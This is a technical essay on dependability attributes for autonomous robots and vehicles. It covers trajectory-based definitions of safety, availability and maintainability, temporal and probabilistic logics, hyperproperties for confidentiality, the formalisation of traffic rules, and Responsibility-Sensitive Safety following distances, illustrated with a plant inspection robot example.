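| Other | Functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility | Trustworthiness, sustainability, social and cultural norms | Autonomy, perception, cognition |

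A capability describes what a system can do, and increasing one can make the system worse in other ways. If the inspection robot's owners raise its level of autonomy, it will work further from human help, and its safety may fall. Avižienis and colleagues use "dependability" for all the attributes together, but in LENS it is one of eight capabilities, the ability to perform tasks "without systematic errors". Engineers usually call an error systematic if it recurs whenever the same conditions do. Read strictly, the LENS definition would not cover a camera that fails at random.

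Trustworthiness is a single entry in Farrell and colleagues' list, based on four ethical principles, but Chance and colleagues use it as the overall term and divide it into functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability and ethics. They have no separate category for safety and place avoiding harm under ethics. They object that Avižienis and colleagues' attributes neglect ethics and verifiability, and may be too specific to computing.

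The objection is fair, since none of the six attributes covers a robot that follows workers around or cannot explain a collision. But a longer list does not by itself give engineers more to calculate. Chance and colleagues acknowledge that standards for qualities such as fairness and adaptability are missing. A longer list also contains more conflicts between attributes. For example, to explain a collision afterwards, the robot would have to store the images it acted on, which improves transparency but reduces workers' privacy because the plant would hold many photographs of them.

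### Behaviour as a set of trajectories

Rüdiger, Wagner and Badreddin went the other way and shortened the list. They introduced their definitions in *Behavior based definition of dependability for autonomous mobile systems* (2007). In *Behavior Based Description of Dependability* (2007), they argued that three attributes are enough for an autonomous mobile system: safety, availability and maintainability. They define all three in terms of how the system behaves over time, using a framework that Jan Willems developed for dynamical systems. A system is a triple

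Σ = (T, W, B).

T is the time axis. W is the signal space, which contains every possible combination of values of the quantities in the model. A trajectory w assigns a point w(t) in W to each time t. W^T is the set of all conceivable trajectories, and the behaviour B is the subset that the model allows.

For the inspection robot, a point in W could consist of its position, its speed v, its distance d from the nearest person, and whether it is taking a photograph. W^T includes absurd histories, such as the robot jumping from room to room. Let B contain only complete patrols that the plant accepts, in which the robot visits its gauges, keeps to marked lanes, drives no faster than one metre per second, and stays two metres from people while it moves. The mission, w_m, is the trajectory in B that the robot is supposed to follow.

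To define safety, Rüdiger and colleagues surround B with a larger safe area S, and say that leaving S has catastrophic consequences. The system is safe if

w(t) ∈ S for all t ∈ T, where S ⊇ B.

With constant braking force, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, and the robot needs 1.5v² metres to stop. Let S contain the states in which d is greater than 1.5v². If the robot passes a worker at full speed and a distance of 1.8 metres, it has broken the two-metre rule and left B, but it remains in S because it could still stop in time. At 1.2 metres it is outside S, even if the worker jumps aside. S is deliberately cautious, since the robot leaves it before anyone gets hurt. The definition also allows S to equal B, in which case every failure counts as unsafe.

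This definition suits the drone better than the usual one, which requires a failing system to stop in a way that causes no harm. S can contain flight paths that lead to a landing site and exclude hovering with a nearly empty battery. But the definition works only if W includes the relevant parts of the surroundings. If a point in W gave only the robot's own position and speed, no choice of S could express that the robot must not hit a worker.

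A system is available at time t if w(t) ∈ B, and its availability is measured by the probability that this holds. The robot is available at 10:15 if what it is doing at that moment is consistent with an accepted patrol.

Maintainability means that the system can return to B in bounded time, either by itself or with human help, and so it covers replanning as well as a technician's work. Let w₁ be a trajectory that has left B by time 0. The definition requires a recovery path w that lasts until time t, and an allowed trajectory w₂ to follow afterwards. Joined together, they form a new trajectory w′:

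- w′(s) = w₁(s) for s < 0
- w′(s) = w(s) for 0 ≤ s ≤ t
- w′(s) = w₂(s − t) for s > t

If the robot has drifted out of its lane, w₁ is the drift, w might be a twenty-second drive back to the lane, and w₂ is a patrol it can continue from there.

### Repairing the definitions

Rüdiger and colleagues use B in two senses. In Willems's framework, B contains the trajectories that are possible under the model, but a definition of failure needs the set of trajectories that users accept. In their 2008 chapter, they illustrate B with a small train whose behaviour they derive from Newton's law. A train that runs past its platform still obeys Newton's law, so it never leaves B. The definitions make sense only if B contains the accepted trajectories, as in the robot example, and a separate set, here called P, contains the physically possible ones.

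The expression w(t) ∈ B also needs repair. B contains whole trajectories, while w(t) is the robot's condition at one moment, so the expression treats a single frame as a possible member of a collection of films. One remedy is to collect all the states through which allowed trajectories pass,

B* = {b(s) : b ∈ B, s ∈ T},

and to require w(t) ∈ B*. This also makes sense of the condition S ⊇ B, because S and B* both contain states. But B* loses the order of events. A robot that circles in an empty corridor is always in an allowed state, since some correct patrol passes through every point of its circle, yet it never photographs a gauge.

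A stricter remedy requires the whole record up to time t to be the beginning of some trajectory in B. This excludes circling, but after one failure the robot could never become available again, because the failure stays in the record. A workable definition compares only the last few minutes, for example five, with stretches of equal length from allowed trajectories. A correct patrol includes a photograph about every ninety seconds, so five minutes of circling match no part of it. However, the robot may count as unavailable for up to five minutes after it has recovered.

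Rüdiger and colleagues left reliability out of their short list because they considered it redundant once a designer had set requirements for availability. This is true if the required availability is one at every moment, because the robot may then never fail. Any lower requirement only sets an upper limit on the reliability it guarantees, since the probability of working throughout a period cannot exceed the probability of working at any moment in it. Reliability can be far below availability. For example, the robot with a long-run availability of 0.980 has a probability of only 0.368 of running for 100 hours without a failure. In the 2008 chapter, Rüdiger and colleagues define reliability again, as staying in B throughout the interval from 0 to t, and note that the two measures are equal for a system that nobody can repair.

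Taken literally, the definition of maintainability allows any function to serve as the recovery path w, including one in which the robot drives through a wall. It should at least require the joined trajectory w′ to belong to P. It also does not fix the time limit t in advance. But it demands recovery from every trajectory w₁, even one that ends at the bottom of a lift shaft, which no real robot could achieve. A designer therefore has to choose which failures the robot must recover from, and within what time limit.

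The recovery path also need not stay in S. Suppose a forklift pushes the robot behind a barrier, and the only way back crosses a lane in which it could not stop in time for an oncoming forklift. (S would have to cover forklifts as well as people.) The robot is maintainable, because a path back exists. It is also safe, as long as it stays where it is. It satisfies both definitions and still cannot resume its patrol safely. The two requirements have to apply to the same path:

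for every chosen failure w₁, there is a possible recovery path w that reaches B within the time limit, with w(s) ∈ S throughout.

*An Integrated Monitor-Diagnosis-Reconfiguration Scheme for (Semi-) Autonomous Mobile Systems*, a later paper from the same laboratory by Luo, Wagner and colleagues, describes how a system might carry out such a recovery. The scheme gives each layer of a robot's control software its own monitoring, diagnosis and reconfiguration.

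The short list also omits confidentiality. Rüdiger and colleagues argue that unauthorised access to a mobile robot's information does not make it less dependable, and that the operating system can take care of confidentiality. Their argument was doubtful in 2007 and is more doubtful for a robot connected to a plant's network. An intruder who reads the robot's map learns the layout of the site, and one who reads its passwords may later take control of its motors.

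They leave out integrity because they consider severe alterations already covered by safety. Some alterations make a robot leave S, but others don't. For example, an intruder could replace today's photographs with last week's. The robot would drive correctly and every w(t) would stay in B* and S, but operators in the control room would read the wrong pressures. If a valve then burst, the harm would come from an integrity failure that the three remaining attributes don't cover. A designer could include the alteration in the model by adding the stored photographs to W, but only after thinking of that attack.

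### Measuring the distance from the mission

Each of the three attributes either holds or fails for any particular trajectory. In papers published in 2008, the authors added a measure of how closely a robot follows its mission and two versions of a method for predicting that measure while the robot is still moving. One of these papers, *Behavior Based Dependability Estimation* (2008), uses Willems's technical definition of an autonomous system, which has little to do with choosing actions. Under this definition, a system is autonomous if any two trajectories in B that agree for all t < 0 are identical, so the past completely determines the future.

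A pendulum that nobody touches is autonomous in Willems's sense because its past determines its future. The inspection robot is not, because two patrols can be identical until a worker steps into the corridor in one of them. It would be autonomous only if W described the workers and everything else that affects the robot. The paper calls this determinism an important assumption for its model, but its simulation adds random noise to the robot's wheels, so the same past can lead to different futures.

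The other paper, *Behavior Based Estimation of Dependability for Autonomous Mobile Systems Using Particle Filter* (2008), contains the clearest version of the measure. For a completed mission of length t_m,

D = 1 − (1/t_m) ∫ ε²(τ) dτ,

where the integral runs from 0 to t_m. If the only concern is the robot's distance from its mission trajectory, the penalty at each moment is

ε²(τ) = 1 − exp(−((w(τ) − w_m(τ))/w_dev)²).

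The penalty is 0 when the robot is exactly where it should be and approaches 1 as it moves away. The designer chooses w_dev, and a smaller value makes the measure stricter. A particle filter predicts D by keeping many estimates of the robot's state and favouring those that fit the sensor readings. In a simulated run, the prediction came close to the value measured afterwards, and D fell fastest in the turns, where the robot could not follow its mission exactly. This is modest evidence, since the test used a single simulated robot and disturbances added by the experimenters.

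Averaging over time causes a more serious problem, because a brief, dangerous deviation can lower D less than a long, harmless one. Let w_dev be half a metre. If the inspection robot drives a harmless 25 centimetres to one side of its planned line for an hour, the penalty is 0.221 throughout and D is 0.779. If, on another hour-long patrol, it follows the line perfectly except for three seconds in which it swerves two metres and runs over a worker's foot, the penalty is almost 1 for those three seconds out of 3,600, and D is 0.999. The paper also proposes a separate penalty that reaches 1 at the edge of S, but this would hardly change the result because it enters the same average.

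The measure also penalises useful replanning. If the robot finds a locked door and takes another corridor, it departs from w_m, even though its owners would want it to take the detour. For predictions, the paper suggests using the smallest deviation from any of several available behaviours, which helps only if one of them resembles the detour. A designer could instead treat all trajectories that complete the patrol as equally good and report the smallest margin to the edge of S separately, so that an hour of accurate driving could not offset three seconds of danger.

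## How are the attributes written in temporal logic?

Rüdiger and colleagues define a robot's attributes in terms of B, the set of trajectories that users accept. A designer cannot list every trajectory in B, but a temporal-logic formula can describe such a set in a line or two, because it is true of the trajectories in the set and false of all others. Some temporal logics also include probabilities and time limits, so they can express requirements on failure and repair that a computer can check against a Markov model.

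### Always, eventually and until

Linear temporal logic (LTL) treats a trajectory as an infinite sequence of states, numbered from 0. If a patrol ends, its last state repeats for ever. The basic formulas are facts about a single state, such as "moving" or "docked", and the symbols ¬, ∧, ∨ and → mean "not", "and", "or" and "if … then". Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, builds everything else from two temporal operators:

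- Xφ ("next φ") holds at position i if φ holds at position i + 1.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds at position i if ψ holds at some position k ≥ i and φ holds at every position from i to k − 1.

"Eventually φ", written ◇φ, is short for true U φ. "Always φ", written □φ, is short for ¬◇¬φ, since φ always holds if its negation never does. A trajectory satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 0.

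The unwritten rule for the solvent room is □(innerShut ∨ outerShut), which requires at least one of the two doors to be shut at every moment. The formula ◇photo1 ∧ ◇photo2 ∧ … ∧ ◇photo40 requires the robot to photograph all forty gauges, in any order. A robot that circles in an empty corridor forever stays within B*, the set of allowed states, but violates ◇photo1. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) combines ◇ formulas in the same way for a robot that must visit every region near a window. Another common pattern is □(alarm → ◇stopped), which requires the robot to stop at some point after every alarm.

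LTL cannot express what the robot could have done instead. Sogokon and colleagues give the example "it is always possible for the robot to reach D", which needs computation tree logic (CTL). The CTL formula AG EF docked means that on all paths (A), at every moment (G), there is some path (E) on which the robot eventually (F) docks. But CTL cannot express ◇□docked, which requires the robot to dock at some point and then stay there for ever.

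### Safety and liveness properties

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a property P as a set of infinite trajectories and defines two kinds. P is a safety property if every trajectory outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation could bring back into P. A violation therefore happens at an identifiable moment and cannot be undone later. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P, so it is never too late for the required event to happen. The rule about the two doors is a safety property, and ◇docked is a liveness property.

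The formula ◇docked requires only that the robot dock eventually, so even after waiting a year, the control room could not show that the robot had violated it. If the robot must dock within an hour, the control room can detect a violation as soon as the hour is up. Adding a deadline therefore turns this liveness property into a safety property.

Many properties belong to neither kind. The formula waiting U doorOpen requires the robot not to stop waiting before the door opens, which is a safety property, and it also requires the door to open eventually, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of one safety property and one liveness property. They used topology, but the argument also works in plain terms:

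1. Let P be any property, and let C contain every trajectory whose finite beginnings can all continue into P. C is the smallest safety property that contains P.
2. Let L contain every trajectory that is either in P or outside C. A trajectory in both C and L must be in P, so P is the conjunction of C and L.
3. L is a liveness property. Take any finite beginning. If it has a continuation in P, that continuation is in L. If it has none, all its continuations are outside C and therefore in L.

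The split is useful because engineers prove the two parts by different methods. For a safety property, they look for an invariant, which the poster *Autonomous Systems* describes as a set of states that includes every initial state, excludes every unsafe one, and has no transitions leading out of it. For a liveness property, they look for a quantity that keeps falling but cannot fall for ever, such as the number of gauges still to photograph. The theorem would matter less without these methods, since Alpern and Schneider also show that any property is the conjunction of two liveness properties if the system has more than one state.

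### Safety properties and the safety attribute

A safety property need not make a system safer. "Never stop moving", or □moving, is a safety property because once the robot stops, nothing it does later can undo the violation. But a robot that obeyed it could not brake for a worker. Alpern and Schneider's examples of safety properties include first-come-first-served, which in most queues is about fairness and rarely about preventing harm.

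Conversely, the safety attribute may require a liveness property. A drone with a failing motor has to land, so its specification needs ◇landed, preferably with a deadline, as well as □¬collision. Sogokon and colleagues observe that safety-critical requirements in industry include reaching a target state, meeting deadlines, stability and the absence of oscillations. In one of their examples, the bit of an oil-well drill must not damage the pipes by repeatedly sticking and coming free. The safety attribute concerns consequences, so someone has to judge which trajectories would be catastrophic before anyone can write the formula.

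The other attributes also have simple versions in LTL. Gleirscher and Kugele (2019), in *Assurance of System Safety*, start from a reliability requirement on the mean number of steps before something bad happens. If the requirement instead sets a minimum number of steps, and that minimum is infinite, it becomes a safety property, which for the robot is □working. They also observe that a repairable system with non-zero availability is "always eventually good", or □◇working.

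Neither □working nor □◇working is much use to the plant, because a useful requirement needs a time limit and a probability. With a constant failure rate of 0.01 per hour, or any lower rate above zero, the robot's chance of working forever is zero, so it could not satisfy □working. A robot that worked for only one minute a year would satisfy □◇working.

### PCTL and CSL

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) comes from a 1994 paper by Hansson and Jonsson and applies to systems that move in discrete steps. *Verifying Continuous Time Markov Chains*, by Aziz, Sanwal and colleagues, extended the approach to continuous time with continuous stochastic logic (CSL). Both logics replace CTL's "on all paths" and "on some path" with a bound on probability. The formula Pr≥p(φ) holds in a state if trajectories that start there satisfy φ with probability at least p.

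In a PCTL model of the inspection robot, one step could be a one-hour patrol. The formula Pr≥0.9(□≤10 working) then requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the robot completes ten patrols in a row. The robot meets this requirement because its probability of completing ten is 0.905, but it would fail if the requirement were eleven, for which the probability is 0.896.

CSL measures time in hours, so it works directly with the failure and repair rates. Aziz and colleagues' version had a timed "until" operator but could not express a long-run share of time. *Model-checking algorithms for continuous-time Markov chains* describes an extended logic with an operator for this. S≥p(φ) requires φ to hold for at least a share p of the time in the long run. The S in this operator stands for "steady state" and is unrelated to the safe area S.

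The table gives one CSL requirement for each attribute that has a numerical measure. The first three rows use the two-state model, with a failure rate of 0.01 and a repair rate of 0.5 per hour. The safety row uses the three-state model with a detection coverage of 0.99.

| Attribute | Requirement | Formula | Robot's value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | No failure within 100 hours, with probability at least 0.9 | Pr≥0.9(□[0,100] working) | 0.368 | False |
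| Availability | Working at least 98% of the time in the long run | S≥0.98(working) | 0.9804 | True |
| Maintainability | Recovery within 5 hours of a failure, with probability at least 0.9 | failed → Pr≥0.9(◇[0,5] working) | 0.918 | True |
| Safety | Probability of at most 0.1 of reaching Unsafe within 1,000 hours | Pr≤0.1(◇[0,1000] unsafe) | 0.093 | True |

To meet the reliability requirement, the robot would have to fail no more than about once every 950 hours, instead of once every 100. The value for maintainability is 1 − exp(−0.5 × 5), or about 0.918. For safety, the probability of a dangerous failure is about 0.093. If the plant lowered its cap on that probability from 0.1 to 0.01, only the cautious detector would meet it, with a dangerous failure probability of about 0.009.

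In the three-state model, which is the most detailed, the availability formula is false however fast the technicians work, because the system can never leave the Unsafe state and the exact long-run availability is therefore zero. The maintainability formula is also false in this model if "failed" includes Unsafe, because the probability of recovery from that state is zero.

One remedy is to check availability on a model without the Unsafe state and use the safety formula to cover dangerous failures. Another is to compute the probability that the robot is working at a given time. In the three-state model, this probability is 0.971 after 100 hours, 0.889 after 1,000 and 0.368 after 10,000. These values fall slowly enough that the plant could set a meaningful requirement for a planned service life, whereas the long-run value would be zero even for a robot with one dangerous failure in a million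 years.

### How a model checker computes the probability

A probabilistic model checker evaluates a formula from the inside out. It first finds the states in which the basic facts hold, then computes a probability for each state, and finally marks the states in which the probability meets the bound. These marks can serve as facts in a larger formula. For the maintainability requirement, the checker finds the working states, computes each state's chance of reaching one within five hours, and checks that this chance is at least 0.9 for every failed state.

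For a timed requirement, the checker also changes the model so that the system cannot leave a state that settles the answer. If the question is whether the robot fails within 100 hours, the checker removes the transition from failed back to working. Otherwise a robot that failed in the third hour and returned to work in the fifth would look as if it had never failed.

A common way to handle continuous time is to imagine a clock that ticks at random moments and let the system change state only at a tick. For the three-state robot, the clock can tick 0.5 times an hour on average, which is the highest rate at which the robot leaves any state. At a tick, a robot in the safe stop returns to work. A working robot enters the safe stop with a probability of 0.0198 and Unsafe with a probability of 0.0002; otherwise it keeps working. Multiplying these probabilities by 0.5 gives the original rates,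 0.0099 and 0.0001 per hour.

Let xₖ be the probability that a working robot reaches Unsafe within k ticks, and let yₖ be the same probability for a robot in the safe stop. Both are zero for k = 0. After that,

xₖ₊₁ = 0.98xₖ + 0.0198yₖ + 0.0002 and yₖ₊₁ = xₖ.

So x₁ = 0.0002, x₂ = 0.000396, and so on. The clock ticks 500 times in 1,000 hours on average, and nearly always between 430 and 570 times. The checker multiplies each xₖ by the probability of exactly k ticks and adds up the results, which gives 0.093. In PCTL the model already moves in steps, so the repeated calculation is enough without the clock.

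To compute a long-run share, the checker finds groups of states that the system can enter but never leave. In the two-state model, Working and Failed form one such group, and balancing the moves between them gives 0.980. In the three-state model, the only such group is Unsafe alone, so the checker returns zero.

A computer calculates these probabilities to a limited number of digits, which could produce a wrong answer if the true value is extremely close to the bound. Aziz and colleagues proved that a procedure can still always reach the right answer in CSL. The probability is a sum of exponentials, such as 1 − exp(−2.5) for recovery within five hours. By a theorem from number theory, either such a sum simplifies to a number that a computer can compare exactly, or it cannot equal a bound that is a fraction. In the second case, calculating more digits eventually shows whether the sum or the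 bound is larger.

That proof did not provide a practical method. *Efficient CSL Model Checking Using Stratification* (Zhang, Jansen and colleagues, 2012) states that the approximation algorithm that follows from it takes worse than exponential time, and that Baier, Haverkort, Hermanns and Katoen presented an efficient one in 2000.

### How narrowly is a requirement met?

A result of "true" does not show how close the system came to violating the requirement. The robot's availability is 0.9804, which meets the requirement of 0.98, but it would fail if the average repair took three minutes longer. The same problem arises when checking requirements on distance and speed during a single patrol.

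Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to quantities that vary continuously, and its operators can have time limits. Sogokon and colleagues use it to write the collision-avoidance requirement that the distance between a vehicle and an obstacle is always at least some minimum. For the inspection robot, a similar formula is □(d ≥ 2), where d is the distance in metres between the moving robot and the nearest person.

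Besides true or false, an STL formula has a robustness value, which measures how far a trajectory is from changing the result:

- For d ≥ 2 at one moment, the value is d − 2.
- For ¬φ, it is minus the value of φ.
- For φ ∧ ψ, it is the smaller of the two values, and for φ ∨ ψ the larger.
- For □φ, it is the smallest value of φ over the period, and for ◇φ the largest.

Suppose the robot records distances of 5, 3.2, 2.4 and 4 metres. The margins are 3, 1.2, 0.4 and 2 metres, so the robustness value of □(d ≥ 2) is the smallest of these, 0.4 metres. A positive value means that the robot satisfied the formula, and a negative one means that it did not. If every reading were wrong by less than 0.4 metres, the robot would still have kept its distance at those four moments, but a sensor error of half a metre could hide a violation.

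The robustness value avoids the averaging problem in Rüdiger and colleagues' measure D. The patrol on which the robot ran over a worker's foot scored 0.999 on D, but its robustness value is −2 metres. However, because the robustness value is the smallest margin, a robot that came within 2.4 metres of somebody once gets the same value as one that did so all day.

The value also depends on when the sensor takes its readings. If a worker stepped to within 1.8 metres of the robot and back between two readings, the computed margin would still be 0.4 metres. Margins can also have different units. For □(d ≥ 2 ∧ v ≤ 1), a distance margin of 0.4 metres and a speed margin of 0.05 metres per second give a robustness value of 0.05, although metres and metres per second are not comparable. Designers therefore have to divide each margin by a reference amount first, and their choice of amount affects which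 requirement appears closest to failing.

### Integrity and confidentiality

Ordinary LTL can express much of integrity. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, express access control as a requirement that every operation on a trajectory is consistent with its requester's rights. For the robot's stored map, this could be □(mapChanged → editorAuthorised), a safety property that one unauthorised change violates permanently. A failing disk can change the map without an editor, so the designer might add □(storedMap = approvedMap). The formula □(photoSent → takenThisPatrol) would help against an intruder who replaces today's photographs with last week's, provided the model records when the robot took each photograph.

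Confidentiality is harder to express in temporal logic. Access control can stop outsiders from opening the photographs, but secrets can leak without anyone opening a file. Suppose the plant sometimes makes a confidential product and closes a corridor during production. The robot then takes a detour, and a visiting lorry driver can see it reach the loading bay ten minutes late. The robot may also be late on ordinary days, for example when workers block its way, so no single trajectory contains a forbidden event. The leak is the difference between what the driver sees on confidential days and on ordinary ones.

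Clarkson and Schneider conclude that a set of acceptable trajectories cannot express such a requirement, because whether one trajectory is acceptable depends on which others the system allows. They define a hyperproperty as a set of sets of trajectories, where each member set is the complete behaviour of one acceptable system. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) point out that LTL and CTL can refer to only one path at a time, and propose logics that can refer to several. One of these, HyperLTL, adds the symbols ∀π ("for every trajectory π") and ∃π ("for some trajectory π") to LTL.

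Finkbeiner uses HyperLTL to write a policy known as observational determinism:

∀π ∀π′. (lπ ↔ lπ′) → □(oπ ↔ oπ′).

Here l is the public input, o is what an outsider observes, and ↔ means "has the same value as". Any two trajectories with the same public input at the start must look the same to an outsider throughout. This would rule out the leak at the loading bay, but also almost any robot that shares corridors with people, because workers in its way change its arrival time even if the plant has no secrets.

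Generalised noninterference allows for such variation. For any two trajectories, it requires a third that combines the secret input of one with the public input and observations of the other. The robot would meet this policy if it could arrive late or on time whatever the plant was making. But the policy does not account for how often each combination occurs. If the robot were late on 99% of confidential days and 1% of ordinary ones, the formula could hold even though the driver could guess the kind of day correctly almost every time. Finkbeiner mentions extensions of these logics to probabilistic hyperproperties, which could in principle cover such cases.

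Checking a hyperproperty can also take much more computation. Finkbeiner reports that observational determinism takes relatively little computation to check because its formula contains only "for every". Generalised noninterference is harder to check because its formula switches from "for every" to "for some", and each further switch in a formula adds another exponential to the computation required. Most policies of interest need few switches.

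Parts of integrity raise the same problem. Gleirscher and Kugele describe integrity as the absence of unauthorised influence, which is broader than the absence of unauthorised changes. To tell whether an outsider's messages influence the robot's route, an engineer has to compare what the robot does with and without them. Some availability requirements also concern several trajectories. Clarkson and Schneider contrast a limit on the mean response time within each execution, which LTL-style properties can cover in principle, with a limit on the mean over all executions. The second is a hyperproperty because a slow execution is acceptable only if enough others are fast.

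A software update can break a hyperproperty while preserving every LTL formula that held before. Suppose the robot's planner may take either the north or the south corridor, regardless of what the plant is making. An update makes it take the north corridor on confidential days and the south corridor on all others. Every trajectory of the updated robot was already possible before the update, so every LTL formula that held for all the old trajectories still holds. However, anyone who sees which corridor the robot uses can now tell what the plant is making. The robot's developers therefore have to check confidentiality again even after an update that only removes choices.

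## How does an ordinary requirement become a formula, and how can the formula be wrong?

The robot's formulas were short because facts such as "working" and "docked" already had an agreed meaning. Requirements in ordinary language seldom use terms with agreed meanings. For example, German traffic law requires that when a driver moves to the left lane to overtake, "no following road user shall be endangered". A computer that records positions, speeds and accelerations cannot check this until somebody decides what counts as overtaking and as danger.

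### From a traffic rule to a formula

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, divide the work into two steps. Codification puts the rule into logical form and treats each difficult phrase as a fact that is true or false at any moment:

□(beginOvertaking → safeRear).

Concretisation then defines those facts in measurable terms, which takes far more effort. To define "endangered", the team consulted legal commentaries and court decisions, which allow a driver to make the car behind slow down, provided it can do so safely and does not collide. The team therefore requires a safe distance to the car behind, long enough for that car to stop if the overtaking car brakes in an emergency. The law sets no fixed distance, because this depends on both speeds, the road surface and the following driver's reaction time.

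"Overtaking" causes more trouble, though it looks easier to define. Rizaldi and colleagues define it as starting when the car first touches the lane divider and ending when the car is completely back in its original lane. Their program searches a recorded drive for these moments and discards the start if no return follows. By this definition, a driver who cuts in front of a faster car and then stays in the left lane has not overtaken, so the formula holds.

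Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) point out in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* that German courts count passing a vehicle as overtaking. Their own formula, □(laneChange → safeRear), applies to every lane change, so it covers the driver who stays left.

Other vague words need thresholds, and the choice of threshold changes which drivers break the rule. The law lets drivers overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the vehicle they are passing. A court set this difference at 10 km/h for lorries, and Esterle and colleagues use the same value for cars because they found no other. The law also allows passing on the right when traffic is dense, which Esterle and colleagues define as eight or more vehicles within 20 metres.

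Esterle and colleagues tested the definitions on recordings of human drivers in merging traffic in Germany and China. About one lane change in four left too little distance to the car behind, and German drivers followed too closely about 8% of the time. A formula that nearly every driver violates is probably wrong, and the test did expose errors in the definitions. The lane-change figure is harder to interpret. Drivers may take risks, or the assumed reaction time of one second may be too cautious.

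Engineers may also be tempted to weaken a rule after a failed check. The law requires drivers to return to the right lane "as soon as possible", which Rizaldi and colleagues first wrote as □(merging ↔ safeToReturn). A simulated car broke this rule because it did not return at the exact moment it became safe. The car satisfied the weaker □(merging → safeToReturn), but a car that never returns also satisfies that formula. A time limit of a few seconds would preserve more of the law's meaning.

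### Assumptions, guarantees and restricted English

Many requirements are reasonable only in certain environments. Engineers write such a requirement as an environment assumption A and a guarantee G that the system must keep while A holds. For the inspection robot, A could be that the floor is dry enough for the robot to stop within 1.5 metres, and G could be that it never hits a stationary obstacle.

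The obvious formula for the pair, □A → □G, is too weak. If the robot hits a trolley at ten o'clock and somebody spills water at eleven, □A is false for the day as a whole, so the formula holds and excuses the earlier collision. A better version is

¬(A U (A ∧ ¬G)),

which forbids any breach of G at a moment up to which A has always held. The collision at ten then counts as a violation, whatever happens at eleven.

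Pairs of this kind can also describe a learned component. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues recommend recording a component's assumptions about sensor quality and surroundings, along with the conditions its output should satisfy. If an assumption fails, the component should report "unknown". Under such a contract, if something could detect oil on the lens, the robot's recogniser would have to report "unknown" instead of "clear floor". Zheng and colleagues add that writing the contract does not guarantee that the component meets it.

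Many people who know what a system should do cannot write temporal logic. FRET, a requirements tool from NASA, lets them use a restricted form of English and translates it into formulas. Each sentence has slots for when the requirement applies, what triggers it, which component is responsible, how soon it must respond and what the response is. A plant engineer could write, "In patrol mode, when personNear, the robot shall within 2 seconds satisfy stopped." One way to read this in logic is

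□((patrol ∧ personNear) → ◇[0,2] stopped).

The slots require the engineer to choose a time limit, but they do not define "near". The completed formula may also allow behaviour the engineer did not intend. Here the robot could creep towards a worker indefinitely, provided it paused briefly every two seconds. The engineer probably wanted it to stop within two seconds and remain stopped until the worker had moved away.

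### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the best-known attempt to formalise careful driving. RSS was developed at Mobileye, a maker of driving systems, and interprets the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot prevent every collision, because the cars around it could all swerve into it. A driver therefore has to assume that others will behave within reasonable limits, and RSS states those limits as numbers.

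The first of its five rules is not to hit anyone from behind. In the worst case considered, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car takes time to respond, may still be accelerating during that time, and then brakes. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this is negative, where

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars,
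- ρ is the rear car's response time,
- a is its greatest acceleration during that time,
- b_r is the least braking it then applies, and
- b_f is the hardest braking it expects from the front car.

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance from its new speed, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 4 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s². The required gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25, or 40.4 metres. If the rear car's guaranteed braking, b_r, is 6 m/s² instead, the third term falls to 36.75 and the required gap to 22.0 metres. A 30-metre gap is therefore too short if we assume b_r is 4 m/s², but safe if we assume it is 6 m/s².

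Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. They call a situation dangerous when the gap is smaller than d. From that moment, the rear car may accelerate at no more than a for ρ seconds and must then brake at b_r or more until the danger ends. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until then. A collision can happen only after a situation becomes dangerous. By the definition of d, each dangerous situation leads without a collision to either a safe gap or a stopped rear car, and the same argument applies from there.

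The guarantee assumes that the front car never reverses and never brakes harder than b_f. If it braked at 10 m/s² instead of 8, a rear car 40.4 metres behind could hit it at about 6 m/s. A designer could rule this out by setting b_f to infinity, but the required gap would then be 65.4 metres, the same as for a stationary car ahead.

The proof also assumes that b_r is smaller than b_f, but the statement of the formula omits this condition. Suppose a self-driving car with b_r = 8 follows a lorry with b_f = 4, again at 20 m/s. The formula gives a negative number, which implies that a gap of zero is safe. The car actually needs 1.9 metres, because it closes in on the lorry while responding and for a moment afterwards. The formula compares only where the two vehicles would stop, so it misses a collision that happens before then. Rizaldi and colleagues treat this case separately, and they used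 the theorem prover Isabelle to prove that their distance checker is correct.

### Objections to the model

The braking assumptions are also the main target of criticism. In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) accept that RSS offers provable safety. But they argue that allowing for the worst variation in vehicles, roads and weather may make a car far too cautious, and that in some situations nothing can guarantee safety. Weast worked at Intel, which owned Mobileye, so some of this criticism was internal. In the example, a car that had to allow for ice under its own wheels (b_r = 2) and dry road under the car ahead would need a gap of 95.5 metres, which other drivers would soon move into.

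Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They describe the parameters as a trade-off between a model that is rarely wrong and one that lets traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the values, with different ones for rain, ice and snow. In *Paving the Way Toward Safer Roads for All*, Shashua (2017) likewise presents RSS as a way to start a discussion among carmakers and regulators. Even if regulators set the values, a car would still have to recognise ice before it could apply the right ones.

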